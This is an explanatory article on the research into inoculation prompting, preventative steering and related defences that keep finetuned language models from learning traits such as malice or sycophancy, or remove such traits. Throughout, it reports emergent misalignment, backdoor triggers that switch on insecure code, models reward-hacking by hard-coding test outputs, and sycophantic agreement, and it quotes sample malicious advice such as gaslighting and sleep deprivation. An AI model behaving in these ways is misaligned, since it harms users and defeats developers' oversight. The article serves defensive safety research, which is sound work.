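# Can defensive training reverse a trait that a finetuned language model already expresses?

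## What is the difference between preventing a trait and removing one?

Finetuning is the further training of a language model on a fairly small set of examples, after the training that gave it a general command of language. Companies and researchers finetune models to give them a skill, a tone or a field of knowledge, but the models often pick up other tendencies too. If the answers in the training set flatter the user, invent facts or recommend cruelty, the finetuned model tends to do the same in conversations unrelated to the training set. A general tendency like this is called a trait. Researchers have used malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), making up facts and talking like a pirate as test cases.

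Some training methods let a model train on data that would normally teach it a trait while picking up much less of that trait. The two most relevant here are inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the trait to the training examples, and preventative steering, which adds a vector that induces the trait to the model's internal state. Both methods use these additions only during training. They began as ways to protect a model that does not have the trait yet. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) also tested them on models that already had the trait, and the two methods gave different results.

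### What finetuning changes inside a model

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting, isolation and humiliation.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training text:

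L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually comes next. It adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was. Before any finetuning, Qwen's average loss on the malicious answers was 3.703 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.5% per token.

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each of the billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Here, the training software computes the gradient on a batch of 32 examples, moves every trainable weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Three passes through the malicious data take roughly 440 steps and about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the model gives malicious answers to questions that were not in the data.

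A language model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers. For each token, a long vector of activations, called the residual stream, passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. Broad tendencies often correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Pushing the activations along this direction made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and pushing them the opposite way made finetuned models that had turned malicious give fewer of them.

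One can also take the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation h instead of a weight. Its negative, −∂L/∂h, is the direction in which h would move to lower the loss. Training changes h only indirectly, through the weights that produce it, but this quantity shows which way the data push h. On the clean Qwen model, malicious data push the activations further along the malice direction.

Most of the experiments in this field do not adjust all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product acts as a correction. In the notation of *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many such adapters at once:

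W′ = W + AB

If W has h rows and d columns, A is h by r and B is r by d, where the rank r is much smaller than h or d. Grant and colleagues used a rank of 64. At that rank, adapting a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix means training 512,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Together, A and B form the adapter, which engineers often merge into W after training.

### How a judge model scores a trait

Because answers are free text, researchers usually have a second language model grade them. Grant and colleagues asked each finetuned model 20 open-ended questions and collected ten answers to each question. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 100, given the question and a description of the trait. The researchers scored each answer by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A model's trait expression is the mean score over its 200 answers. The clean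 model, meaning the model before any finetuning on malicious data, scored 0.0 for malice, and the finetuned model scored 91.7.

An average can hide a wide spread. Two of the models that Grant and colleagues trained with a defence had average malice scores of 33.3 and 31.6, but only 30% and 36% of their answers, respectively, scored 50 or more. Such a model gives some harmless answers and some vicious ones, rather than being mildly malicious all the time.

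A model can also score low because it is broken. When Grant and colleagues steered the model far too strongly, it produced strings of programming terms, which scored 0 for malice. The judge therefore also grades coherence, meaning whether the answer is well formed and fits the question.

The scores also depend on the judge. Grant and colleagues had a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, regrade 192,000 answers. The first judge had found a significant difference between two groups of answers in 5,005 comparisons, and the second judge never found a significant difference in the opposite direction. But its scores were typically about 8 points higher, and almost 32 points higher for some groups in the middle of the scale. Rankings therefore hold across judges much better than absolute scores do, and it makes little sense to compare a 30 from one paper with a 30 from another.

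### Two starting points

Prevention and removal start from different models. Prevention trains a clean model on data that show the trait, and aims to keep the model from acquiring it. Removal starts from a trait-trained model, which earlier finetuning has already made express the trait without being asked to, and aims to reduce that expression. In one removal experiment, Grant and colleagues, who use the terms "prevention" and "cure", finetuned Qwen on moderately malicious answers until it scored 34.3. They then trained that model on malicious data again, with and without a defence.

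The literature on harmful finetuning usually sorts defences by when they are applied. *Surgery* (2026), a defence paper, separates methods that work during finetuning from methods that afterwards restore a harmed model by altering its weights or activations. A survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), likewise describes the later methods as repairing a model whose safety training has already failed. Sorting by timing leaves no natural place for a defence that works while finetuning a model that is already harmed. Sorting by whether the model was harmed before that finetuning began avoids this problem.

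### Three meanings of "reversed"

A claim that a method "reverses" a trait can mean at least three things, and one can easily be true without the others. In an invented example, a clean model scores 2 for malice, then 60 after finetuning on malicious advice. Its owners train it further on similar data, and the score rises to 80 without a defence or 65 with one.

- *Lower than undefended continuation.* The control is the same starting model, trained further on the same data with no defence. The invented method passes, because 65 is below 80.
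- *Lower than the starting point.* The method fails. The model came in at 60 and left at 65, so it is more malicious than before.
- *Back to the clean model's level.* The method fails by a wide margin, since 65 is nowhere near 2.

One could truthfully claim that this method reduces malice by 15 points, even though the model would end up worse than it started.

The opposite mismatch also occurs in measured results, where the score falls without any defence. In Grant and colleagues' experiment with the model that started at 34.3, further training on malicious data with no defence ended at 30.3, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.15). In a second experiment, where the first round of malicious training had been shorter, the score fell from 41.3 to 32.5, again with no defence. If a defended run had shown the same drop, anyone who compared only its start and end scores would have credited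 the defence with those roughly 9 points.

| Second round of training (start: 34.3) | Final malice score | Lower than undefended continuation? | Lower than the start? | Back to the clean level (0.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.3 | (control) | slightly | no |
| Inoculation, one of three prompts drawn at random per example | 29.9 | no real difference | slightly | no |
| Inoculation, one fixed prompt (average over six prompts) | 25.5 | yes | yes | no |
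| Preventative steering | 2.1 | yes | yes | nearly |

A claim that a defence removed a trait needs a comparison with continued training without the defence, because that comparison shows whether the defence had any effect. Someone deciding whether to release the model will care more about how far it is from the clean model. The clean model's score for a trait need not be zero. Clean Qwen scores 20.4 for making up facts and 77.7 for optimism, so a finetuned model that scores 78 for optimism is at about the clean level. Even when a model returns to the clean level on ordinary questions, the trait can survive in a form that appears only when the context contains certain cues.

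### Why train on bad data a second time?

A model that already gives malicious advice might be trained on more of it by accident. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage* that in realistic training it is hard to guarantee that the data is free of misaligned, toxic or adversarial examples. For example, a company might finetune a model on customer conversations in spring, overlook the bad ones, and train it again in autumn on conversations from the same source. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also mention deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the data.

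The other reason is that the bad data may contain something the developer wants. Tan and colleagues call this problem selective learning. In their example, the answers to school mathematics problems are all rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model finetuned on these answers learns both traits, but the developer may want only the capitals. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give a more practical example, a code sample that is well documented but has a security hole.

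Filtering out the bad examples leaves little training data when most examples are mixed in this way. Dymkiewicz and colleagues built six such datasets, including one whose answers give harmful financial advice in proper technical terminology. They trained models on only the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted trait. These models kept much less of the wanted behaviour than models trained on a full-sized clean set. Repeating the small set to match the amount of training increased the wanted behaviour but made the answers worse, and in some setups many answers failed a basic validity check.

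These experiments began with models that did not yet have the unwanted trait. The reasons for using mixed data apply equally to a model that already has it, if its owner still wants the skill. If the trait was trained into a separate low-rank adapter, the owner could also remove the adapter to recover the clean model, but would lose everything else the model learned through it. Someone who has only the merged model can't do this.

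Ordinary repair instead finetunes the trait-trained model on good examples, each of which shows the behaviour the developer wants. This can take little data. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that finetuning on insecure code had made broadly malicious, and finetuning it on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the malice on their test questions. A developer who has plenty of good examples has little reason to start with another method. Defending a model during further training on bad data is harder, because there may be no examples that show the model how to behave without the trait.

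### Emergent misalignment

The malicious GPT-4o in that repair experiment is a case of emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice on health, law and other subjects. One of their models, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

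In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the term more strictly. Both the question and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the subject of the finetuning data, and the change must not be merely a loss of ability. For example, bad medical advice from a model finetuned on bad medical advice does not count.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report the rate of misaligned answers rather than an average score. The judge commonly grades alignment from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues warn that these rates depend on the judge, the thresholds and the choice of questions. Rao and colleagues found that even the length of the training answers affects how readily a model becomes misaligned and recovers.

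In one study of emergent misalignment, prevention worked but removal did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions, present in the model before finetuning, that carries the broad misbehaviour. When the researchers took those directions out of the residual stream throughout finetuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Editing the weights after finetuning instead did not remove the disposition.

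## How do preventive methods keep a clean model from learning a trait?

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence or two of text during finetuning, and preventative steering adds a vector. Both rest on the same idea. Finetuning changes a model's weights because the model gives the training answers too low a probability. If the addition makes the model malicious during training, malicious answers should become more probable, so the weights should need to change less. The developer then removes the addition, which ideally removes the malice too. Grant and colleagues found that this idea fits prompting better than steering, because strong steering makes the malicious training answers less probable but still protects the model.

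### Adding a prompt

A finetuning set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a user's message and y is the answer the model should learn. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait and inserts it into every x to form x′, leaving y unchanged. Training minimises the usual next-token loss on y, given x′ instead of x. After training, the model receives messages without the instruction. The method needs no new answers and no access to the model's activations, so it also works through a commercial finetuning service.

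Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, put it in the user's message because the model lost less of its ability at the task that way in early trials.

In the clearest example of inoculation, Tan and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish." No training answer was in English, yet when a neutral prompt asked the model to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained without inoculation. When the inoculation prompt was about capital letters instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish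 with ordinary capitalisation. The result depends on the test prompt, and the rate of capitalised English fell from 75% to 35% without the request to be concise.

Inoculation also works on part of a dataset. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. With an inoculation prompt on the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

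The same researchers then tested emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat at their task, and odd tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Finetuning on each made GPT-4.1 misbehave broadly. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers for all three datasets, although the model still gave them very rarely. The test had only eight questions, with 100 answers to each, so it covers few situations.

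The inoculated models kept the narrow habit that the data taught, so the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. That suits a developer who wants the habit without the broad malice, but someone who wants to get rid of the insecure code would need a different prompt. Some of the broad malice may also remain, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models misbehave under some other system prompts.

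An inoculation prompt can also describe when a trait should appear. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with a backdoor, a hidden cue that switches bad behaviour on. It held 6,000 examples of insecure code, whose questions contained a trigger, and 6,000 examples of secure code, whose questions did not. A model trained on this set gave misaligned answers when it saw the trigger and normal answers otherwise. They then trained with a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. The trigger lost most of its effect, even though the prompt did not name it. A prompt that mentioned malice but no trigger weakened the effect much less.

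### Does the model still learn the skill?

Wichers and colleagues measured how much of the wanted ability survives inoculation. They used four kinds of training data, each of which teaches something useful together with something unwanted:

- solutions to Python problems that pass the visible test by hard-coding its expected output;
- restaurant reviews to be rated by sentiment, where reviews that mention ambience always have high ratings;
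- mathematics help in which the user's proposed answer is always right, so the model learns to agree;
- Reddit replies that are persuasive and rude.

In the programming experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-7B, a base model not yet tuned to follow instructions, entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. The researchers think it learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples without adopting the cheating.

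The mathematics experiment shows that a prompt can reduce one trait while leaving another unchanged. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, learned to praise users and tell them they were right. Most prompts stating that the user's solution was correct made the finetuned model less likely to agree with wrong answers. Prompts that asked for praise made it praise people less, but most left it just as likely to agree. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

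Adding an inoculation prompt to data without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly hurt performance at the main task in any of the four settings. This matters because a developer may not know which examples are bad. In the Reddit setting, however, the model became worse at following general instructions as a side effect. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

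### Which prompts work?

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by testing it on the clean model first. The more strongly a prompt brings out the trait before training, the better it should keep the model from learning the trait during training. In four of the five cases they examined, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how well it protected the model was between 0.57 and 0.90.

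They also offer a simple formula for why this should be so:

T_after − T_before = k (T_data − T_prompt)

T_before is the clean model's trait expression without the prompt, and T_prompt is its expression with the prompt. T_data is the trait level in the training answers. T_after is the finetuned model's expression after the prompt is removed. The formula assumes that training continues until the model, with the prompt present, matches the data. The factor k is the fraction of that change that carries over to conversations without the prompt.

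Suppose the clean model scores 0 for malice and the training answers score 90. Ordinary finetuning brings the model to 90. If a prompt already raises the clean model to 80, training only has to add 10, so with k = 1 the model ends at 10 without the prompt. A prompt that raises it to 100 would push the final score below 0, if the scale allowed negative scores.

The researchers tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini. One dataset contained playful, brief answers, and a prompt asking for brevity blocked almost all of the brevity while leaving most of the playfulness. Another dataset contained empathetic, playful answers. A prompt asking for playfulness blocked the playfulness but also much of the empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 measurements on these two datasets, k was consistently close to 1.

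The formula does not predict every result. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen2-7B cheat at programming, so T_prompt was no higher than T_before and the formula predicts no protection. The prompts still protected the model. In the mathematics experiment, three prompts that strongly brought out agreement with the user worked poorly as inoculations. Testing prompts on the clean model is therefore a low-compute way to discard weak candidates, but the final choice requires a training run.

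The wording of an inoculation prompt can also matter in ways that have little to do with its meaning. Tan and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it produce about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A copy finetuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls, even one about hating them, prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the copy had learned to favour the word "owl" rather than to like the animal.

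### Adding a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It uses a persona vector, which captures the difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. Grant and colleagues followed the same recipe to make one for malice:

1. Ask the clean model questions that invite malice, once under a system prompt telling it to be evil and once under "You are a helpful assistant."
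2. Have a judge model grade the answers. Keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 for malice and the other scores below 50.
3. For each remaining answer, average the activations at every layer over the tokens of the answer.
4. At each layer, subtract the mean for the helpful answers from the mean for the evil ones.

The result is one vector per layer, but training uses only one of them. Grant and colleagues added the vector v to the output h of the 20th of the model's 28 layers:

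h̃ = h + εv

The later layers receive h̃ instead of h. The researchers add the vector at every token of every training example, and the steering intensity ε sets how much they add. Training updates only the low-rank adapter and leaves the vector fixed. After training, they stop adding the vector and use the model as usual.

The method keeps a model from becoming malicious by adding a vector that pushes it towards malice during training, which may seem backwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't have to move in that direction by itself. Subtracting the vector from a finished model is a different method, which tries to suppress a trait the model has already learned.

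Steering takes slightly more setup than prompting. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed a vector in less than one hour on a graphics processor. The practical obstacle is access, because a developer who can only upload examples to a finetuning service cannot change the model's activations.

### Making the two methods comparable

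The malicious data for the Grant study came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The researchers prompted the model to give evil answers to questions, then used a filter to keep the most malicious ones. The main experiment used these answers, called the "Heavy" set. A milder "Medium" set contains answers to similar questions, but with subtler manipulation. For example, it includes advice to deprive someone of sleep before important conversations to make them more open to other perspectives.

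Grant and colleagues finetuned the model on these sets with each defence in turn. The steering run used the malice vector. For each training example, the prompting run drew an instruction at random from a bank that included, for example, an instruction to prioritise cruelty. These instructions came from the same collection that had produced the malicious answers for the vector. The other training settings were the same.

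Steering gets stronger as ε rises, and prompting gets weaker as the bank grows. Comparing them at arbitrary settings would show little, because the choice of settings could favor either method.

The researchers solved this by adding a harmless trait to the data. They rewrote every malicious answer in capital letters, so that the model could learn both to be malicious and to write in capitals. An ideal defence would stop the model from learning malice but still let it learn to write in capitals. They measured the harmless trait by counting capital letters, which needs no judge. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers to a set of calibration questions were capitals.

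They then picked the smallest prompt bank that let through at least half as much, which had three prompts and gave 54.8% capitals. Of the steering intensities they tried, ε = 2 came closest to this, with 50.8%. At these settings, the malice scores on the same questions were 31.5 for prompting and 37.5 for steering, compared with 91.9 for no defence.

The results on a separate set of questions show the trade-off at other strengths:

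| Defence while training on malicious answers in capitals | Malice score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Bank of two prompts | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| Bank of three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Bank of five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Bank of ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
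| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Every setting of either method that almost eliminated the malice also kept the model from learning the harmless style of writing in capitals. This is a serious drawback if the data also contain a skill that the developer wants the model to learn.

The comparison in the table also depends on the matching rule. Keeping half the capitals is a reasonable requirement, but others are possible. A developer who wanted to keep about 80% would choose five prompts or ε = 1.5, and steering would look clearly better, scoring 45.7 on malice against 61.5. A developer who did not care about the capitals could use one prompt or ε = 9, and the methods would be about equal. Steering is also easier to adjust, because going from two prompts to three raises malice from 2.1 to 32.7, with no setting in between.

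### How well the defences work on malicious data

On the original Heavy data, without the capitals, the undefended model reached a malice score of 91.7. Steering at ε = 2 kept the score to 33.3, and the bank of three prompts kept it to 31.6. On the Medium data, the undefended model reached 34.3, compared with 1.3 under steering and 2.0 with the prompts. At these matched strengths, both methods prevent nearly all of a moderate trait and about two thirds of an extreme one.

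Stronger settings also prevent nearly all of the extreme trait. On the Heavy data, malice reached only 1.7 with a single fixed prompt and 2.8 with steering at ε = 9. Under weak settings, it reached 75.7 with a bank of ten prompts and 63.3 with steering at ε = 1.

In the Grant study, one fixed prompt protected a clean model trained on sycophantic data better than a bank of three did, although one might expect varied wording to make a defence more robust. Nine prompts, each used alone, gave an average sycophancy score of 5.6, compared with 41.1 for a bank of three and 94.1 without a defence. This effect explains why Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues, who generally used one fixed prompt, got strong protection, while the main prompting runs in the Grant study, which used three, got partial protection. Grant and colleagues suspect that using the same prompt at every step of training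 is what matters, because the prompts in a bank looked no weaker individually.

With steering, malice rises early in training and then stays level, whereas with the prompt bank it rises gradually. A short training run can therefore make prompting look better than it would after a longer one. In the experiment with capitals, the model trained with three prompts had 9% of the undefended model's malice after one pass through the data and 35% after three. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs of the same problem in their programming and Reddit experiments, and suggest that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. They propose mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve that understanding.

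### Would any addition protect the model?

Another possible explanation for these results is that the model merely learns when to be malicious. If every malicious example comes with an unusual prompt or vector, the model could learn to treat that addition as a cue and behave well without it. In that case, the content of the cue would not matter, and a prompt about the weather should protect as well as one about cruelty.

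Grant and colleagues tested this on the clean model with the Heavy data. They replaced the malice vector with a random vector of the same length, and separately with a sycophancy vector scaled to that length. They also replaced the malice prompts with random sentences, neutral instructions and requests for sycophancy. They used one fixed prompt in each of these runs so that the comparison favoured the replacements.

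| Addition during training | Share of undefended malice that remained |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 98% |
| Sycophancy vector | 95% |
| Random sentence | 97% |
| Neutral instruction | 95% |
| Request for sycophancy | 66% on average |

Arbitrary cues gave almost no protection. The results for prompts requesting sycophancy are harder to interpret, because malice scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt. Some prompts evidently protect against a trait they do not mention.

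Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with emergent misalignment from insecure code. The prompt about malice and a prompt describing subtle errors in the assistant's code both worked, but a prompt very similar to the second that didn't mention errors did not.

They also showed that a meaningless prompt can work as an inoculation prompt, but only if the model already associates it with the trait. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt, and it still answered in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob". German spread to the Bob prompt when they used a neutral prompt in the second stage instead, or when they skipped the first stage and trained with "You are Alice".

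This rules out the idea that any cue will do, but it leaves room for the model to learn some cues. The experiment with malicious answers in capitals is evidence of such learning. A single prompt that described one obvious feature of the data, the capital letters, and didn't mention malice kept the model's malice to only 18% of the undefended level. Grant and colleagues note that one would expect this if the model ties the whole pattern of answers to the prompt.

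How broadly a prompt acts depends on the training recipe. The researchers repeated the experiment with Tan and colleagues' settings, which include a higher learning rate, a smaller adapter, one pass through the data and the prompt in the system message. Under these settings, the prompt about capitals left 79% of the malice. The prompt about malice left 39% of the capitals, compared with 2% under the original settings. Claims that inoculation removes one trait and leaves the others alone therefore need to be tested under the recipe the developer plans to use.

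### Other ways to prevent a trait

Developers can also change the data, the training objective or the parts of the model that learn.

**Filtering** removes bad examples before training. It is the obvious choice when bad examples are separate from good ones and easy to spot, but it leaves too little to train on when most examples mix good and bad content, as in the datasets that Dymkiewicz and colleagues built.

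With **a safety instruction at use**, developers train the model as usual and then prompt the finished model to behave well. Wichers and colleagues used this as a baseline, and every inoculation prompt in their programming experiment outperformed it. In the mathematics experiment, they tried seven instructions warning the model that the user might be wrong, and even the best reduced sycophancy only slightly.

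**Mixing in good data** gives the model examples of good behaviour alongside the harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against emergent misalignment and concluded that interleaving carefully selected safety data currently works best. It greatly reduced broad misalignment and still let the model learn harmless tasks, though they did not test a wide range of these tasks because their computing budget was limited. Unlike prompting and steering, the method requires suitable safety data.

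**Penalising distance from a reference model** discourages the finetuned model from straying too far from the clean one. The training objective becomes

L_total = L + βD

where L is the usual loss, D measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the clean model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the study by Kaczér and colleagues, this penalty reduced misalignment outside the subject of the training data by about 95%, and so did steering with persona vectors. The penalty needs no description of the unwanted trait, which helps when nobody knows in advance what the data will teach. But it has no means of telling a wanted change from an unwanted one, so a large β can also hold back the skill that the developer is training for.

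**Blocking a direction** stops the model from using part of its activations while it trains. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the trait, training replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

h · u is the amount of h that lies along u, so h′ has no component along u. Blocking removes the trait direction during training, whereas steering adds it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking several directions at once prevented broad misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call their version of blocking concept ablation finetuning.

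A related method, gradient routing, lets a model learn a trait but tries to control where in the network it is learned. It masks parts of the gradient during training, which Tan and colleagues say can concentrate the trait in particular areas. They suggest that inoculation might work similarly, but by tying the trait to a context instead of a location.

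## Why can a defence work on a clean model and fail on a trained one?

At matched strengths, steering and prompting protect a clean model about equally well. But on the model that already had a malice score of 34.3, steering removed nearly all of the malice during a second round of malicious training, while a bank of three prompts did no better than no defence.

The most likely explanation is that removing the pressure to learn a trait does not create pressure to unlearn it. Without pressure in either direction, a model stays as it was, whether clean or malicious. To remove the trait, training has to push the weights away from it. Grant and colleagues measured this push under each defence and altered it directly to see whether the outcome changed.

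### Measuring the push towards malice

Grant and colleagues compared the negative gradient −∂L/∂h with the malice vector v by taking the cosine of the angle between them at each token t, and then averaging over the tokens:

C = average of cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v)

A cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The data push the activations towards malice if C is positive (an amplifying signal) and away from it if C is negative (an attenuating signal).

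The researchers measured C on the clean Qwen model at the layer where they add the vector. They ran 200 examples from the Heavy data through the model with and without each addition, and also recorded the loss.

| Addition to the clean model | Gradient cosine with the malice vector | Loss on the malicious answers (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 |
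| Three malice prompts (average) | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Malice vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 |

The malice prompts cancel about four fifths of the push towards malice, and the vector reverses it. All the cosines are small because v is one direction among thousands and most of the gradient at any token comes from other things, such as which word comes next. But a small push can add up over hundreds of training steps if it keeps the same direction.

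A random vector of the same length also creates a push against itself, even stronger than the malice vector's, but it doesn't reverse the push towards malice. Without steering, the data hardly push the activations along the random direction, so there is almost nothing to reverse. This fits the earlier result that a random vector gives almost no protection.

The researchers repeated the measurement for five other traits on the same model and for malice on three other models. Steering made the cosine negative every time. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it shifted the cosine between 2.0 and 15.8 times as far as prompting did. But the size of the shift does not show which defence will protect better, and the measurement gives the wrong prediction for some cases of steering.

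This measurement also differs from what training does, because a weight change that suits one token also moves the activations at other tokens. To check how much this matters, Grant and colleagues took one plain gradient step on all the weights for each of 100 malicious examples, then switched the defence off and measured how the activations had moved. At the steered layer, steering during the step turned the movement away from malice for all 100 examples, and prompting did so for 93. The main experiments used low-rank adapters, a different optimiser and hundreds of steps, so this is only a partial check.

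The finished models are more direct evidence. Compared with the clean model, the activations lay 5.7 units further along the malice direction after undefended training and 2.2 units further after training with the three prompts. After steering, they lay 7.0 units in the opposite direction. So the prompts reduced the shift towards malice, while steering shifted the activations away from it even though the clean model had no malice to remove.

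### What happens once the model has the trait

Grant and colleagues also compared the clean model with one they had already finetuned on the Medium data. On these data, the undefended cosine was 0.0141 for the clean model and −0.0039 for the trait-trained one. (These figures pool the tokens of all examples, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table.) The cosine also changed sign within a single undefended run on the Heavy data, falling from 0.0122 at the start to −0.0041 at the end.

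Once a model has learned to give malicious answers, training on the data no longer pushes it to become more malicious, so a defence that works by cancelling that push has nothing to cancel.

The signs of the cosines alone do not explain the results. In the trait-trained model, the three prompts removed no more malice than undefended training did, even though they moved the cosine from −0.0039 to −0.0108, an apparent push away from malice. Six prompts, each used alone, removed a little more. Among these, training with the prompt that had the weakest attenuating signal (−0.0062) ended at a malice score of 24.4, and training with the one that had the strongest (−0.0139) ended at 25.7. Steering gave a much more negative cosine, −0.0414. The cosine therefore distinguishes steering from prompting, but does not predict which prompt will remove more malice.

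One possible reason is that the trained model's gradient points away from malice but is very short, which a cosine would not show because it measures only direction. Grant and colleagues suggest that the trained model already predicts the malicious data well, which leaves little loss for a prompt to lower. Consistent with this, single prompts removed about twice as much malice, relative to undefended training, from models whose first round of malicious training had been shorter. Those runs also used different random seeds, so the shorter training may not be the only cause. Short gradients probably don't fully explain the failure either, because the optimiser in these runs, AdamW, rescales its steps and partly compensates for them.

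Steering adds a vector that creates a new error, and training lowers the loss by correcting that error. Steering therefore does not depend on how much loss is left.

### The "explaining away" account

Before these measurements, Tan and colleagues had suggested that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising, and they applied this idea to emergent misalignment. They hypothesised that examples of insecure code suggest malign intent, which moves the model away from its usual helpful character. In their account, a prompt that describes the assistant as malicious "explains away" that intent, so there is less pressure on the model's general character to change.

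They found some support for this when they tracked the probabilities of different answers during their experiment with capitalised Spanish. When the training data included the inoculation prompt about Spanish, the probability of capitalised English answers to a neutral prompt quickly became very high, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers soon stopped rising.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extended the idea to several other defences. They studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Such training rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the starting model. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to message x, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible model is

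π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The reward may mix several concepts. For example, if people prefer answers that happen to flatter them, part of the reward comes from flattery. A defence explains flattery away if it accounts for that part in some other way, so the model doesn't have to learn to flatter.

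Prompting and steering do this by temporarily making flattering answers more probable. Filtering removes the examples in which flattery predicts the preference. Reward shaping subtracts a flattery score s from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

A moderate strength λ cancels the part of the reward that comes from flattery, so training doesn't push the model to flatter more or less than before. With a larger λ, flattery lowers the reward, which reverses the push and trains the model to flatter less than it did at the start.

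Bhalla and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained four models on a public preference dataset that made them comply with harmful requests more often. Reward shaping most consistently made the models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and the researchers could strengthen the effect by increasing its weight. They point out that filtering can only block what the data would teach, while reward shaping can also strengthen the opposite behaviour.

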